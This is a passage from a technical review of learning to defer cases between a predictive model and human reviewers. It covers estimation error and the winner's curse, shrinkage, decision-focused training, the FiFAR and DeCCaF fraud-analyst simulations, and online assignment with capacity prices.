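Ziliaskopoulos, Vinel and Smith (2026), in *The Curvature of Regret in Contextual Linear Optimization*, prove that these sudden jumps smooth out over many cases, and that for small errors the average loss grows with the square of the error. Halving the errors cuts the loss to about a quarter, because about half as many decisions change and each wrong decision adds about half as much loss. Once the estimates are fairly good, further improvements of the same size therefore reduce the loss by less and less.

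### Calibration does not make the promise reliable

One remedy is to calibrate the estimates, so that errors occur in 10% of the cases with a predicted error rate of 10%. This helps because the optimiser adds and compares the estimates. But organisations usually check calibration over all of an expert's cases, while the optimiser assigns the expert those where their predicted performance is unusually good compared with everyone else's. Estimates that are right on average can still be too optimistic for those cases.

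*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) tests the standard method for evaluating new assignments, which uses a predictive model to estimate what would have happened under them. The paper applies the method to matching refugees to cities with limited places. In a simulation that closely resembled the real setting, except that no assignment could improve employment over a random one, the method still estimated gains of around 60%. Published studies of refugee matching had reported gains of 22% to 75%.

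The researchers also prove that the false gains can persist even when the model is accurate and calibrated, the historical assignments were random, and the models for choosing and evaluating the plan are trained on separate data. In one example, the outcome rises steadily with the level of a treatment, then drops to zero over the last 1% of the range. A straight line fits the data almost perfectly, but it recommends the maximum level, where it predicts nearly the best possible outcome and the real outcome is zero. Of 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that estimated gains from data-driven decisions, 53 relied on this kind of evaluation.

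The criticism by Bastani and colleagues doesn't show that refugee matching fails. After they shared it, one of the original research teams established gains with a method that doesn't rely on a predictive model. Such methods use past cases that were assigned to reviewers at random, and count only those where the new plan would have chosen the same reviewer. With ten equally likely reviewers, about 100 of 1,000 past cases would count. The comparison is fair but imprecise, and larger teams need more past cases to make it.

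### Shrinkage

Another remedy is to pull unreliable estimates towards an average. A shrunken estimate has the form

$$\tilde s = w\,\hat s + (1-w)\,\bar s, \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n},$$

where $\hat s$ is the original estimate, $\bar s$ is the average saving for similar pairings of cases and experts, $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true savings around that average, and $\sigma^2/n$ is the variance of the estimate's error after $n$ observations. The fewer the observations, the closer the result is to the average.

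If the average is 4 and the estimate of 8 for Ana on case 3 has a weight of one half, the estimate shrinks to 6. This is below the boundary of 7, so the system returns to the right plan, assuming the other estimates are based on enough data to stay almost unchanged. Shrinking all the estimates by the same proportion towards the same average would lower the predicted saving but not change the ranking of plans that use both slots.

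*Post-Experiment Decisions* (2026) describes a growing body of research on such adjustments, in which deliberately biasing an estimate can reduce the expected loss from the decision. But shrinkage can also introduce the errors that an optimiser exploits. Bastani and colleagues show that regularisation, which discourages extreme predictions, can produce false gains where data are sparse. For example, a new reviewer with few past cases would get roughly the team's average estimate on a rare kind of fraud. If they were in fact bad at it, the system could send them many such cases.

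### Training on decision quality

Decision-focused learning trains the predictive model on the cost of the decisions it leads to. If $x^*(c)$ is the best assignment for costs $c$, and $\hat c$ are the predicted costs, the loss is

$$\ell(\hat c, c) = \sum_{i,j} c_{ij}\,x^*_{ij}(\hat c) \;-\; \sum_{i,j} c_{ij}\,x^*_{ij}(c).$$

In the example, estimates of 8 and −2 for Ana's saving on case 3 are both wrong by 5, so they have the same squared error. But the decision loss is 4 for the estimate of 8 and zero for the estimate of −2.

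This decision loss is hard to minimise directly. Neural networks learn through small changes that reduce the loss, but a small change in an estimate usually leaves the assignment, and therefore the loss, unchanged. Liu reviews smoother substitutes. Decision-focused training can do better when the model is too simple to fit the data everywhere, because it gives up accuracy where the choice is obvious. When the model can represent the truth, ordinary training may learn faster, since the decision loss discards much of the information in the data. Liu also suggests collecting new data where decisions are close. For a review team, that would mean paying for extra labels on cases where two reviewers are nearly tied once capacity prices are included.

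*Melding the Data-Decisions Pipeline* (2018) compared the two kinds of training on several tasks. One task was to predict which pairs across two groups of 50 could be linked, then find the largest matching. Decision-focused training almost always produced better decisions, even though its predictions were sometimes less accurate. The comparison did not involve human reviewers or their workloads.

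Deferral data are also less complete than these methods usually require. *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Black-Box Predict-then-Optimize* (2024) points out that the methods generally assume the outcome of every alternative decision is known for past cases. A bank that sent an application only to Ana doesn't know what Ben would have decided. It would have to pay for duplicate reviews or fill the gaps with predictions, and errors in those predictions would carry into the training.

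Training on decision quality can also lose some of the flexibility of applying limits afterwards, because the values at which the best plan changes depend on capacity. When Ana has one slot, the best plan depends on whether her saving on case 3 is above 7. When she has two, that threshold moves to 3, and a model trained only on days when she had one slot was not trained to be accurate near 3.

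## Fraud-analyst teams: data, method and results

The assignment methods described so far need an estimate of every reviewer's expected cost on every case. Alves and colleagues built a complete system for teams of fraud analysts. It learns these estimates from records with only one analyst's decision per case, then assigns each batch within every analyst's limit. They had no large public dataset of a whole team's decisions on the same cases, so they simulated the analysts. The results depend heavily on how they designed the simulation.

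### The analyst's task

The cases are applications to open a bank account. Some come from fraudsters who impersonate a real person or invent one. An analyst accepts or rejects each application. The bank loses money if the analyst accepts a fraudster, and it loses a customer if the analyst rejects an honest applicant, who may then be left without a bank account or access to credit.

To compare these errors, the researchers needed the ratio $\lambda$ of the cost of a wrong rejection to the cost of a missed fraud. They had no direct figures, so they inferred $\lambda$ from the target of catching as many frauds as possible while wrongly flagging 5% of honest applications. *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration* (Pearson, 2024) describes this target as a common requirement among clients in the industry.

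Suppose a model rejects every application whose estimated probability of fraud is at least $t$. If $t$ is the best cut-off, accepting and rejecting must have the same expected cost for an application exactly at the cut-off:

$$(1-t)\,c_{\mathrm{FP}} = t\,c_{\mathrm{FN}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \lambda = \frac{c_{\mathrm{FP}}}{c_{\mathrm{FN}}} = \frac{t}{1-t},$$

where $c_{\mathrm{FP}}$ is the cost of a wrong rejection and $c_{\mathrm{FN}}$ the cost of a missed fraud. The researchers' model met the 5% target at a cut-off of about 0.051. The formula then gives 0.054, slightly less than the 0.057 they used.

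The larger problem is that the ratio depends on the model. A different classifier would need a different cut-off, which would imply different costs for the same bank. Alves and colleagues acknowledge this and repeat their tests with ratios five times smaller and five times larger, so one missed fraud counts as much as about 88, 18 or 3.5 wrong rejections, depending on the test. The ratio reflects the harm to rejected applicants only if the bank considered it when choosing the 5% target.

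### The Bank Account Fraud data

The applications come from the Bank Account Fraud datasets, which Jesus, Pombal and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Turning the Tables*. They created the datasets because most public machine learning datasets contain images or text, while many high-stakes decisions rely on tables of facts about people. They also wanted data with rare outcomes and patterns that change over time, both of which are common in practice.

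The version used for the analyst teams contains a million applications spanning eight months. A neural network generated them from anonymised records of real applications, so none describes a real person. Each application has 30 features, such as the applicant's income, age and time at their current address. About 1.1% are fraudulent. Models trained on the data tend to raise more false alarms about applicants aged 50 or over.

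The analysts see only a small part of this data. Alves and colleagues trained an alert model on the first three months and set its cut-off on the fourth, when it caught 57.9% of the frauds and flagged 5% of the honest applications. At these rates, 10,000 applications would include about 110 frauds. The model would flag 64 of them and 495 honest applications, so about one alert in nine would be a fraud.

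The other 46 frauds would never reach an analyst, so better assignment could not help catch them. The team's results are limited by how well the model orders the top of its list, which is measured by precision at $k$. In the later months, the alert model's catch rate fell to 52.1%.

### How FiFAR simulates 50 analysts

An assignment method can choose any analyst for a case, so testing it requires knowing what each analyst would have decided. In *FiFAR*, Alves and colleagues identify only two public datasets of real decisions suitable for training such methods with several experts. One has 4,374 chest X-rays and 22 experts. The other has 1,471 tweets and 170 crowd workers, who labelled about 87 tweets each. Both datasets are small for learning which kinds of case each person gets wrong.

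The FiFAR (Financial Fraud Alert Review) dataset adds the decisions of 50 simulated analysts to the Bank Account Fraud data. Earlier researchers had also simulated experts, but more simply. Madras and colleagues trained a second model to act as the human. Because that model learns in the same way as the classifier, and from much of the same information, the two may agree too often. Mozannar and Sontag's simulated expert was perfect on some categories of image and guessed on the rest, so a deferral system only had to learn which categories belonged to each group.

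A FiFAR analyst starts with the correct answer and reverses it with a probability that depends on the application. For analyst $j$ and application $x$, the two error probabilities are

$$
\begin{aligned}
P(\text{reject} \mid \text{honest}, x) &= \sigma\big(\beta_0 - \alpha z_j(x)\big), \\
P(\text{accept} \mid \text{fraud}, x) &= \sigma\big(\beta_1 + \alpha z_j(x)\big),
\end{aligned}
\qquad
z_j(x) = \frac{w \cdot x + w_M M(x)}{\sqrt{w \cdot w + w_M^2}}.
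$$

Here $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ turns any number into a probability. The weights $w$ determine how the features influence the analyst, and $w_M$ does the same for $M(x)$, a rescaled version of the alert model's score. $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ set the analyst's basic error rates, and $\alpha$ controls how much the errors vary between applications. All of these parameters can differ between analysts.

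A higher $z_j(x)$ makes the analyst more willing to accept the application, whether or not it is honest. For example, with $\beta_0 = -1$, $\beta_1 = -1.6$ and $\alpha = 4$, the error rates are:

| $z_j(x)$ | Chance of rejecting an honest applicant | Chance of accepting a fraudster |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 50% | 7% |
| 0 | 27% | 17% |
| 0.25 | 12% | 35% |

Suppose $z = -0.25$ for Ana and $z = 0.25$ for Ben on the same application, because they pay attention to different features. Ana is the better choice if the application is fraudulent, and Ben if it is honest. With $\lambda = 0.057$, Ana has the lower expected cost if the probability of fraud is above about 7%. A good assignment therefore requires estimates of both the probability of fraud and how each analyst behaves.

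The 50 analysts belong to four groups with similar overall error rates. Standard analysts use the alert model's score and twelve features on average. Sparse analysts use fewer features, and model-agreeing analysts follow the score more closely. Unfair analysts are especially likely to reject honest applications from older people. Some analysts perform worse than the model.

The FiFAR scenarios combine batches of 250 or 5,000 applications with deferral rates of 20% or 50%, and have either all analysts present or half of them absent. Where capacities vary, their standard deviation is 20% of the average. In batches of 250 with a 20% deferral rate, the average capacity is one case per analyst. Different teams and repeated random draws bring the total to 300 scenarios.

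### Random assignment wins the first tests

Alves and colleagues used FiFAR to compare three methods. The simplest rejects the 5% of applications with the highest scores, gives the next highest to analysts at random until the analysts reach their limits, and accepts the rest. The other two train a model to predict how likely each analyst is to make each kind of error on a case. One then assigns cases greedily, and the other finds the assignment with the lowest total predicted cost for the whole batch.

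The table gives the range of total costs across four combinations of batch size and deferral rate, with equal capacities and no absences. One unit is the cost of a missed fraud. The alert model alone had a cost of 918.

| Team | Random assignment | Greedy assignment | Batch optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All groups | 750–759 | 776–790 | 765–789 |
| Standard | 731–742 | 757–782 | 773–788 |
| Model-agreeing | 813–816 | 873–905 | 783–810 |
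| Sparse | 752–766 | 738–770 | 737–755 |
| Unfair | 712–736 | 708–726 | 682–714 |

Random assignment did best with the mixed and standard teams. Batch optimisation beat it with the other three teams, whose errors depend on fewer features or have one dominant cause. The researchers suggest that these analysts are easier to model. For the mixed and standard teams, the training data may have contained too few frauds to show which analysts would miss them. The predictive methods mostly reduced wrong rejections but caught fewer frauds.

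Both predictive methods used the same error predictions, so comparing them also tests the assignment step. With the standard team, batch optimisation did worse than greedy assignment in three of the four combinations and no better in the fourth, although it should do at least as well on average when predictions are accurate. We would expect this from the earlier analysis of estimation errors, because an optimiser can choose among more assignments than a greedy rule and is therefore more likely to pick those with overestimated savings.

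Absences had an effect only when analysts handled a large share of the work. With the mixed team and a 50% deferral rate, removing half of the analysts raised the cost of batch optimisation from about 767 to 782. At a 20% deferral rate, absences made no clear difference.

The predictive methods improved fairness. With the mixed team, the false rejection rate for the better-treated age group was about 30% of the other group's rate under random assignment, and between 32% and 37% under batch optimisation. Equal rates would give 100%. The model had learned that analysts were more likely to reject honest older applicants.

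### How DeCCaF learns and assigns

Alves and colleagues then developed a more successful method, the deferral under cost and capacity constraints framework, or DeCCaF. It works as follows:

1. The system collects past alerts. Each one has a correct answer, one analyst's decision and the identity of that analyst. In the experiments, the alerts had gone to analysts at random, which gave about 2,900 decisions per analyst.
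2. It trains a classifier on these alerts to estimate the probability of fraud.
3. It trains a single model of the whole team, called the human expertise model. This takes an application, the alert model's score and an analyst's identity, and estimates the probability that the analyst would decide correctly.
4. For a new batch, it calculates the estimated probability of being correct for automatic acceptance, automatic rejection and each analyst.
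5. A solver chooses the assignment with the highest total probability of correct decisions within the workload limits.

The third step deals with the missing labels. A separate model for Ana would learn only from the alerts she reviewed. A shared model uses decisions by all the analysts to help identify difficult alerts, and it also takes the analyst's identity as an input, so its predictions for Ana and Ben can still differ. Sharing should help most when analysts make similar mistakes and each has reviewed few cases.

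The costs enter through the training loss. For past alert $i$, let $m_i$ be the analyst's decision, $y_i$ the correct answer and $q_i$ the model's estimate of the probability that they match. The loss is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \Big[\mathbf{1}\{m_i = y_i\}\log q_i + \mathbf{1}\{m_i \ne y_i\}\log(1-q_i)\Big],$$

where $w_i$ is 1 for a fraud and $\lambda$ for an honest application. The classifier uses the same weights. If 11% of alerts are frauds and $\lambda$ is 0.057, the frauds have nearly 70% of the total weight. An analyst who catches most frauds but often rejects honest applicants will therefore get a high estimate.

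These weights lead to the right choice between decision-makers on one case, but the last step doesn't fully account for cost when cases compete for the same analyst. Let $p(x)$ be the ordinary probability that application $x$ is fraudulent, and let $q_j(x)$ be analyst $j$'s probability of being correct after weighting. The expected cost is

$$c_j(x) = \big[p(x) + \lambda(1-p(x))\big]\big[1-q_j(x)\big].$$

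The first factor is the same for every analyst, so it doesn't affect who is best for a single case. But it varies between cases, and the published objective leaves it out. Suppose Ana has one free slot. She would raise the weighted probability of a correct decision by 10 percentage points on an application with a 50% chance of fraud, and by 20 points on one with a 2% chance. DeCCaF would assign her the second application and save about 0.015, although the first would save about 0.053. Multiplying each probability by the missing factor, which can be calculated from the classifier's estimate, would fix this. The experiments don't show how much difference the correction would make.

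The researchers assigned cases using CP-SAT, a general solver from Google that runs several search strategies at once. It can find good assignments quickly but may take much longer to prove that one is the best. Letting it run for more than 60 seconds brought no significant improvement.

### Results in six scenarios

The tests combined two cut-offs for the alert model, which flagged 5% and 15% of honest applications, with the three values of $\lambda$, giving six scenarios. Each scenario had its own team of nine simulated analysts. The researchers ran each scenario 25 times, once for each pairing of five random histories of who had reviewed which alerts with five sets of capacities. Analysts had equal capacities in one set and different ones in the other four.

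The system had to meet these capacities exactly. Like each analyst, the classifier had a quota, usually about a tenth of the alerts. People therefore decided the rest, about 90%, and the system could not vary how much work it automated.

Alves and colleagues compared DeCCaF with four alternatives. The first rejected every alert, the second let the classifier make every decision, and the third assigned alerts at random within the quotas. The fourth was one-vs-all, Verma and colleagues' method for deferring to several experts. Here it trained a separate model for each analyst and assigned alerts greedily, one at a time. Alves and colleagues added cost weights to it as well.

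The table gives average costs per 100 alerts, with a missed fraud costing 1.

| Honest applications flagged | $\lambda$ | Classifier only | Random | One-vs-all | DeCCaF | Reduction from one-vs-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0114 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 6% |
| 5% | 0.057 | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 | 6% |
| 5% | 0.285 | 14.08 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 | 8% |
| 15% | 0.0114 | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 15% |
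| 15% | 0.057 | 4.01 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 | 10% |
| 15% | 0.285 | 6.93 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 | 7% |

DeCCaF had the lowest average cost in every scenario. Alves and colleagues report an average reduction of 8.4% but don't name the method they compared DeCCaF with. It was probably one-vs-all, because the rounded figures in the table give an average reduction of 8.8% from that method.

One-vs-all did no better than random assignment in three of the six scenarios, including the two in which DeCCaF's lead over it was largest. DeCCaF's average reduction is 7.8% when measured against the best alternative in each scenario.

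DeCCaF had almost no advantage in the first row's scenario, where it beat one-vs-all in 52% of runs and random assignment in 56%. Neither is a statistically significant majority. In the other five scenarios, it beat one-vs-all in 76% to 100% of runs and random assignment in 88% to 100%.

The first row is the scenario where wrong rejections cost least and frauds make up a larger share of the alerts. The simulated analysts in that team missed very few frauds, so the models had few examples of the most costly errors to learn from. For both alert rates at this value of $\lambda$, the models ranked the analysts' chances of being right no better than random guessing.

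But this cannot be the whole explanation, because DeCCaF won clearly in the other scenario with the same $\lambda$. The researchers point out that a system that can't tell the analysts apart can still gain by choosing the right alerts for the classifier. The classifier's estimates were more reliable, but in both scenarios letting it decide every alert was no better than rejecting them all.

The researchers also repeated the tests at $\lambda = 0.057$ with fewer past decisions. Both learned methods got worse, and DeCCaF did about as well as one-vs-all or better.

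### What made the difference

Alves and colleagues conclude that modelling the analysts jointly has benefits. Their experiment can't establish this, because DeCCaF both uses a shared model of the analysts and optimises the whole batch, while one-vs-all does neither and handles cases one at a time. Giving the one-vs-all estimates to DeCCaF's solver would have separated these effects.

Measurements of the models only partly support the conclusion. The shared model was slightly better on average at ranking an analyst's decisions by their chance of being correct. Its probabilities were better calibrated than those of one-vs-all at $\lambda = 0.057$, but worse at 0.285. DeCCaF still had lower costs at 0.285, which suggests that the solver helped reduce them.

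The contrast with the *FiFAR* results is also hard to interpret. DeCCaF beat random assignment in five of its six scenarios, while the earlier predictive methods did worse than random assignment with standard and mixed teams. DeCCaF used cost weights in training and predicted only whether an analyst would be right, not which of four kinds of outcome would occur. Its teams also had nine analysts instead of 50, so the same number of past cases would provide more than five times as many decisions per analyst. A bank with a large team might therefore see results closer to those in *FiFAR*.

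The 25 runs of each scenario also provide less evidence than 25 separate teams would, because they share the same analysts and test alerts, and each random history appears in five runs. The researchers warn that their confidence intervals may be unreliable because there were so few runs. All six teams used the same feature weights, so corresponding analysts had the same preferences in every scenario and differed only in their basic error rates. The results show that DeCCaF can cope with different costs, but they give little evidence of how it would perform with analysts who weigh the features differently.

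### The case for and against simulated analysts

With simulated analysts, researchers can know every analyst's decision on every case, including decisions that no bank would pay to collect. They can also change one property of a team while keeping the applications the same. Comparisons of this kind showed that random assignment does better than prediction for some teams and worse for others. Feedzai (2025) has released FiFAR as open source together with OpenL2D, a framework for creating simulated analysts, so other researchers can test different assumptions.

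Alves and colleagues say in *FiFAR* that researchers should prefer real analysts' decisions to simulated ones when real ones are available, and that a bank would need decisions from its own experts to train a working system.

These results call for caution mainly because the researchers chose how much the analysts could contribute. For the DeCCaF teams, they drew each analyst's average cost from a distribution centred on the classifier's cost and required it to be no more than 70% of the cost of rejecting every alert. They argued that employing much weaker analysts would make no sense. That is reasonable for a test of assignment methods, but it means that the savings from using people depend partly on how good the analysts were assumed to be.

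The differences between the simulated analysts are also assumed. For each analyst, most features had a 70% chance of having no influence, and the others had random weights. Real analysts may have trained together, follow the same written rules and make the same mistakes. If so, there would be less to gain from matching cases to people. Real specialists may instead differ more than the simulated analysts, and the gains could then be larger.

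The simulated errors depend only on information that is also available to the human expertise model. A real analyst might phone the applicant or examine a document that isn't in the data, and the model could not predict the result from the recorded features. This could make real analysts more accurate than simulated ones but harder to assign well. Pearson lists access to additional information as one of the main reasons to involve people.

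New kinds of fraud are also easier for a simulated analyst to detect than for a real one. The simulation starts with the correct answer and adds errors, so a new kind of fraud affects the analyst only if it changes the features that influence those errors, whereas a classifier has to learn the pattern from past data. In all six DeCCaF scenarios, assigning cases at random across the team and the classifier had a lower cost than using the classifier alone, even though the analysts' target costs were centred on the classifier's. Pearson, who used almost the same method to create analysts, expected changes in the data to hurt the classifier more than the analysts.

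The simulated analysts' accuracy also doesn't fall as their workload rises, and they don't improve with practice or consult colleagues about difficult cases. An assignment system could affect all three. If Ana receives every application with a suspicious address, she may get better at recognising them while Ben loses the skill, and the original estimates would then understate the difference between the two analysts.

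The simulated analysts make their errors independently, while real colleagues may all fail on the same application. This simplification matters less than it seems to, because each case goes to one decision-maker and the expected cost depends only on that person's chance of error. In a study of majority voting, it would be a serious flaw.

Assignment can also distort how an organisation judges its staff. Under random assignment, every analyst gets a similar mix of cases, so a manager can compare their error rates fairly. DeCCaF might give the best analyst the hardest cases, which would make that analyst's record look worse. Alves and colleagues suggest giving everyone some randomly chosen cases from time to time, to compare analysts fairly and to keep the training data up to date.

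Randomly assigned cases would also make it possible to test an assignment method on real analysts' decisions before using it. As with refugee matching, the test would count only past alerts that went to the analyst DeCCaF would have chosen. With nine equally likely analysts, that would be about 3,200 of 29,000 alerts. If 12% were frauds, they would include nearly 400 frauds, enough for a rough estimate of the cost. None of the experiments in *FiFAR* or the DeCCaF paper used decisions by real analysts.

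### When the bank doesn't know the correct answers

DeCCaF's training also assumes that the bank eventually learns whether every past alert was fraudulent. In practice, the bank may discover months later that an application it accepted was fraudulent, but it often can't find out whether a rejection was wrong, because the customer goes elsewhere. If the bank treated every rejection as correct, the human expertise model would rate the strictest analysts as the most reliable.

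Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, studies the related problem of when to automate decisions in systems that approve, review or block transactions. The method automates decisions for a range of scores only if recent random audits show a low enough error rate in that range. Deng proves that past data alone cannot guarantee the current error rate, because outcomes not yet observed could all be errors or all be correct. Any guarantee therefore needs an assumption about how quickly the risk can change.

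The analysts who review the difficult cases also do the audits. In tests with simulated audits on three financial datasets, the method automated 67% to 84% of events if the risk was assumed not to change. The human workload was 24% to 46% of all events. On one dataset, these figures were 84.4% and 24.1%, which add up to more than 100% because analysts also audited some of the automated events. Too few audits delayed automation, and too many added more work than they saved.

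The capacity problem is harder for a bank than in DeCCaF's tests because the bank has to reserve some analyst time for learning the correct answers, even though another use of that time might save more money today.

### Unfamiliar fraud and smaller teams

A model of analysts trained on old applications may make confident but poor assignments when fraudsters change their methods. Pearson tested this by adding random noise to a fifth of the test alerts. The 500 scenarios combined five kinds of noise with teams of one to five analysts, five deferral rates from 10% to 50%, and four amounts of training data.

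The classifier's AUC fell from 0.68 on the unaltered alerts to 0.50, the same as guessing, on the alerts with the most noise. The average gap between its predicted probabilities and the actual frequency of fraud rose from 5.6 to 36.2 percentage points. An optimiser that relied on those predictions could easily leave the wrong alerts with the classifier.

Pearson proposed two remedies. One measures how similar an alert is to the training data and pulls the predictions for unfamiliar alerts towards 50%. This reduced the gap on the noisiest alerts to 30.1 points but raised the gap on unaltered alerts to 7.6 points. It helped the models of the analysts much more, restoring their ability to rank correct decisions to about what it was without noise.

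The other remedy changes the assignment rule for unfamiliar alerts by replacing the detailed prediction for each analyst with that analyst's average accuracy on past cases. It also gives these alerts less weight in the optimisation when the batch shows signs of a change in the data. This is similar to shrinkage, but it applies only when there is reason to doubt the detailed estimates.

Pearson reports that both methods beat existing ones, especially when the data changed. *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration* (Pearson, Alves and colleagues, 2026) reports the same overall result for two such methods in fraud detection. The comparison in Pearson's thesis used one-vs-all estimates with a constraint solver, a stronger version than the one DeCCaF was tested against. But it did not include DeCCaF's shared model of the team, so it doesn't show which approach is better. Random noise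 is also a crude imitation of fraudsters, who deliberately change their applications to avoid detection.

*PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026), another simulator, provides evidence about team size. It models Pix, the Brazilian instant-payment system, in which the paying bank cannot reverse a completed transfer. The bank can allow a payment, block it or hold it for an analyst. A held payment goes through if nobody decides in time, even if a skilled analyst would have recognised it as fraud.

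The researchers set the simulator's parameters using statistics from Brazil's central bank where they could, and registered the rest as assumptions. When they checked the results against published figures, the simulator reproduced the share of stolen money recovered in 2025 to within 0.6 percentage points, but it failed to reproduce the figures for February to April 2026. FiFAR has no comparable check of its analysts against real ones.

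Zeimarani and colleagues compared a rule with fixed score cut-offs to one that also took the analysts' queue into account. The fixed rule did better with a full team. Halving the team removed this advantage and shifted the comparison toward the queue-aware rule in all 20 pairs of simulations. Ten new simulations did not confirm an early result suggesting that the queue-aware rule would already be ahead with two-thirds of the team.

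The best method can therefore depend on how many analysts are available. DeCCaF's tests varied how the work was divided among the analysts, but people always reviewed about nine-tenths of the alerts. The tests provide no direct evidence about a bank whose analysts can review only a tenth of its alerts.

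## Assigning cases as they arrive

The batch methods need every case in a batch before they can assign any. A bank may have to answer an applicant within minutes, before the rest of the day's applications arrive. The bank must then decide whether to use an expert's time on the current case or save it for a later case that might need it more.

### Using a slot now or saving it

The four cases arrive in the order 4, 3, 2, 1, and Ana and Ben can take one each. Greedy assignment gives them the first two cases and saves only 3. The table compares this result with assignment using the earlier prices of 5 for Ana and 3 for Ben, where a reviewer takes a case only if the saving exceeds that reviewer's price.

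| Case, in order of arrival | Ana's saving | Ben's saving | Greedy assignment | Prices of 5 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | −1 | Ana | Model |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | Ben | Model |
| 2 | 7 | 2 | Model | Ana |
| 1 | 9 | 8 | Model | Ben |

Using the prices keeps the slots free for cases 2 and 1 and saves 15, the most possible. The result would be the same whatever order the cases arrived in, because the choice on each case depends only on its own savings and the prices.

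But those prices came from solving the whole batch, which the bank can't do before the cases arrive. It has to forecast or learn the prices, and setting them too low or too high reduces the saving. With prices of 2 for Ana and 1.5 for Ben, Ana would take case 3 and Ben case 2, for a saving of 5. With prices of 10 and 9, neither would review anything.

If the bank has a good forecast of the savings, it can work out the value of a slot backwards from the end of the day. Suppose one reviewer has one slot left, and each case's saving $s$ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10. Let $V_k$ be the average saving from the slot when $k$ cases are still to come. Then

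$$V_k = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(s,\, V_{k-1})\big], \qquad V_0 = 0,$$

which gives $V_1 = 5$, $V_2 = 6.25$ and $V_3 \approx 6.95$. With three more cases to come, the reviewer should take the current one only if it saves more than 6.95. The threshold then falls to 6.25, to 5 and finally to zero. Over four cases, this rule saves 7.42 on average. Always taking the first case would save 5, and choosing with hindsight would save 8.

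With several experts, the gap from the best result with hindsight can be larger, even with a perfect forecast of how often each kind of case arrives. *The Power of Multiple Choices in Online Stochastic Matching* (2022) gives an example in which no rule can average more than 70.3% of that result. Once deferred cases can wait in a queue, the expert's backlog also matters. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) derives a threshold that depends on both the backlog and the time left.

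### Learning prices from early cases

A team with many slots can estimate prices from the first cases and apply them to the rest. Devanur and Hayes, in *The Adwords Problem*, developed such a method for search engines, which assign search keywords to advertisers with daily budgets. Agrawal, Wang and Ye (2009), in *A Dynamic Near-Optimal Algorithm for Online Linear Programming*, extended the approach to a much wider class of problems. Applied to a review team that expects $n$ cases, the simplest version works as follows:

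1. The model decides the first $\varepsilon n$ cases, and the system records what each expert would have saved on them.
2. The system finds the best assignment of these early cases, allowing an expert with a total limit of $b_j$ only $(1-\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon\, b_j$ slots. It keeps the capacity prices from this solution.
3. Each later case goes to the expert with the highest saving minus price. If no expert's figure is above zero, or the chosen expert is full, the model decides.

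With 1,000 cases, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and an expert who can take 200, the system learns the prices from 100 cases, assuming the expert has 18 slots for them. A proportional share would be 20. Assuming fewer slots raises the prices slightly, which makes the expert less likely to reach capacity before the end of the day.

Agrawal and colleagues also give a version that recalculates the prices each time the number of past cases doubles, here after 100, 200, 400 and 800 cases. The safety margin shrinks from about 32% to 11% as the estimates improve. This version needs less capacity for the same guarantee.

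The guarantees allow any set of cases but assume that every order of arrival is equally likely. If most frauds arrive at night, the values that the system learned in the morning for reviewers' slots may be wrong. The system must also know roughly how many cases to expect. A reviewer with 100 slots should take the best half of 200 cases but only the best tenth of 1,000, and the system can't tell from the first few cases how many will arrive.

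The third assumption, large capacities, is the hardest for a review team to meet. When the only limit is a total of $B$ reviews, the simple version guarantees at least $1 - 6\varepsilon$ of the best possible saving, provided that

$$B \ge \frac{6 \ln(n/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon^3}.$$

With a million cases and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the team would need about 97,000 reviews for a guarantee of just 40%. Agrawal and colleagues point out that the method may still do well with smaller capacities, but they also prove that when there are $m$ limits and the smallest is $B$, no method can guarantee a proportional loss below the order of $\sqrt{\log m / B}$. Small individual limits therefore restrict what any method can guarantee, and adding experts with separate limits restricts it further.

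### Adjusting prices after every case

Wu and colleagues avoid a separate learning period by changing the prices after each assignment. If agent $j$ should receive a share $\alpha_j$ of the work, the system keeps a running total

$$Q_j \leftarrow \max(0,\; Q_j + a_j - \alpha_j),$$

where $a_j$ is 1 if agent $j$ received the latest case and 0 otherwise. The agent's price is $\eta Q_j$, where $\eta$ controls how strongly the system corrects an uneven workload. Wu and colleagues call $Q_j$ a virtual queue, although no cases wait in it.

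If an agent's target is a quarter of the cases and $\eta$ is 0.5, each case the agent receives raises its penalty by 0.375, and each case that goes elsewhere lowers the penalty by 0.125, to a minimum of zero. An agent whose penalty starts at zero can therefore receive two cases in a row only if it is more than 37.5 percentage points more accurate on the second case than an agent with no penalty. A smaller $\eta$ would give more weight to skill, but the workload could drift further from its target.

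Wu and colleagues prove that the average loss per case is at most $\eta$ plus the loss from learning the agents' abilities. At $\eta = 0.5$, the value in their main experiments, this bound allows a loss of 50 percentage points, so the support for the method comes from the experiments. In the test with hospital images, the error rate was about 23% even with the equal split that suited the two classifiers. A benchmark that learned from all the test data in advance and had no workload limits had an error rate of 16%. Most of the difference therefore came from having to learn while assigning cases.

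### Worst-case guarantees

The usual measure of such rules is the competitive ratio. It is a rule's average saving, as a fraction of the best saving possible with hindsight, on the worst input the rule's assumptions allow. The guarantee of $1 - 6\varepsilon$ is a competitive ratio for cases that arrive in random order.

Without an assumption about the order in which cases arrive, no rule guarantees a useful fraction of the best possible saving. *Edge-Weighted Online Bipartite Matching* (2020) explains this with two possible inputs. Suppose one slot remains and the current case would save 1. If no worthwhile case follows, leaving the current case with the model achieves none of the possible saving. If the next case would save $W$, using the slot now achieves only $1/W$ of the best saving.

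Tossing a coin would achieve about half of the best saving in both situations, but randomizing works less well on longer sequences. Suppose the savings are 1, 100, 10,000 and so on, and the sequence may stop after any of $n$ cases. The rule's choices can't depend on where the sequence will stop, so its chances of using the slot on each of the cases add up to at most 1, and at least one case has a chance of $1/n$ or less. If the sequence stops at that case, the rule achieves little more than $1/n$ of the best saving.

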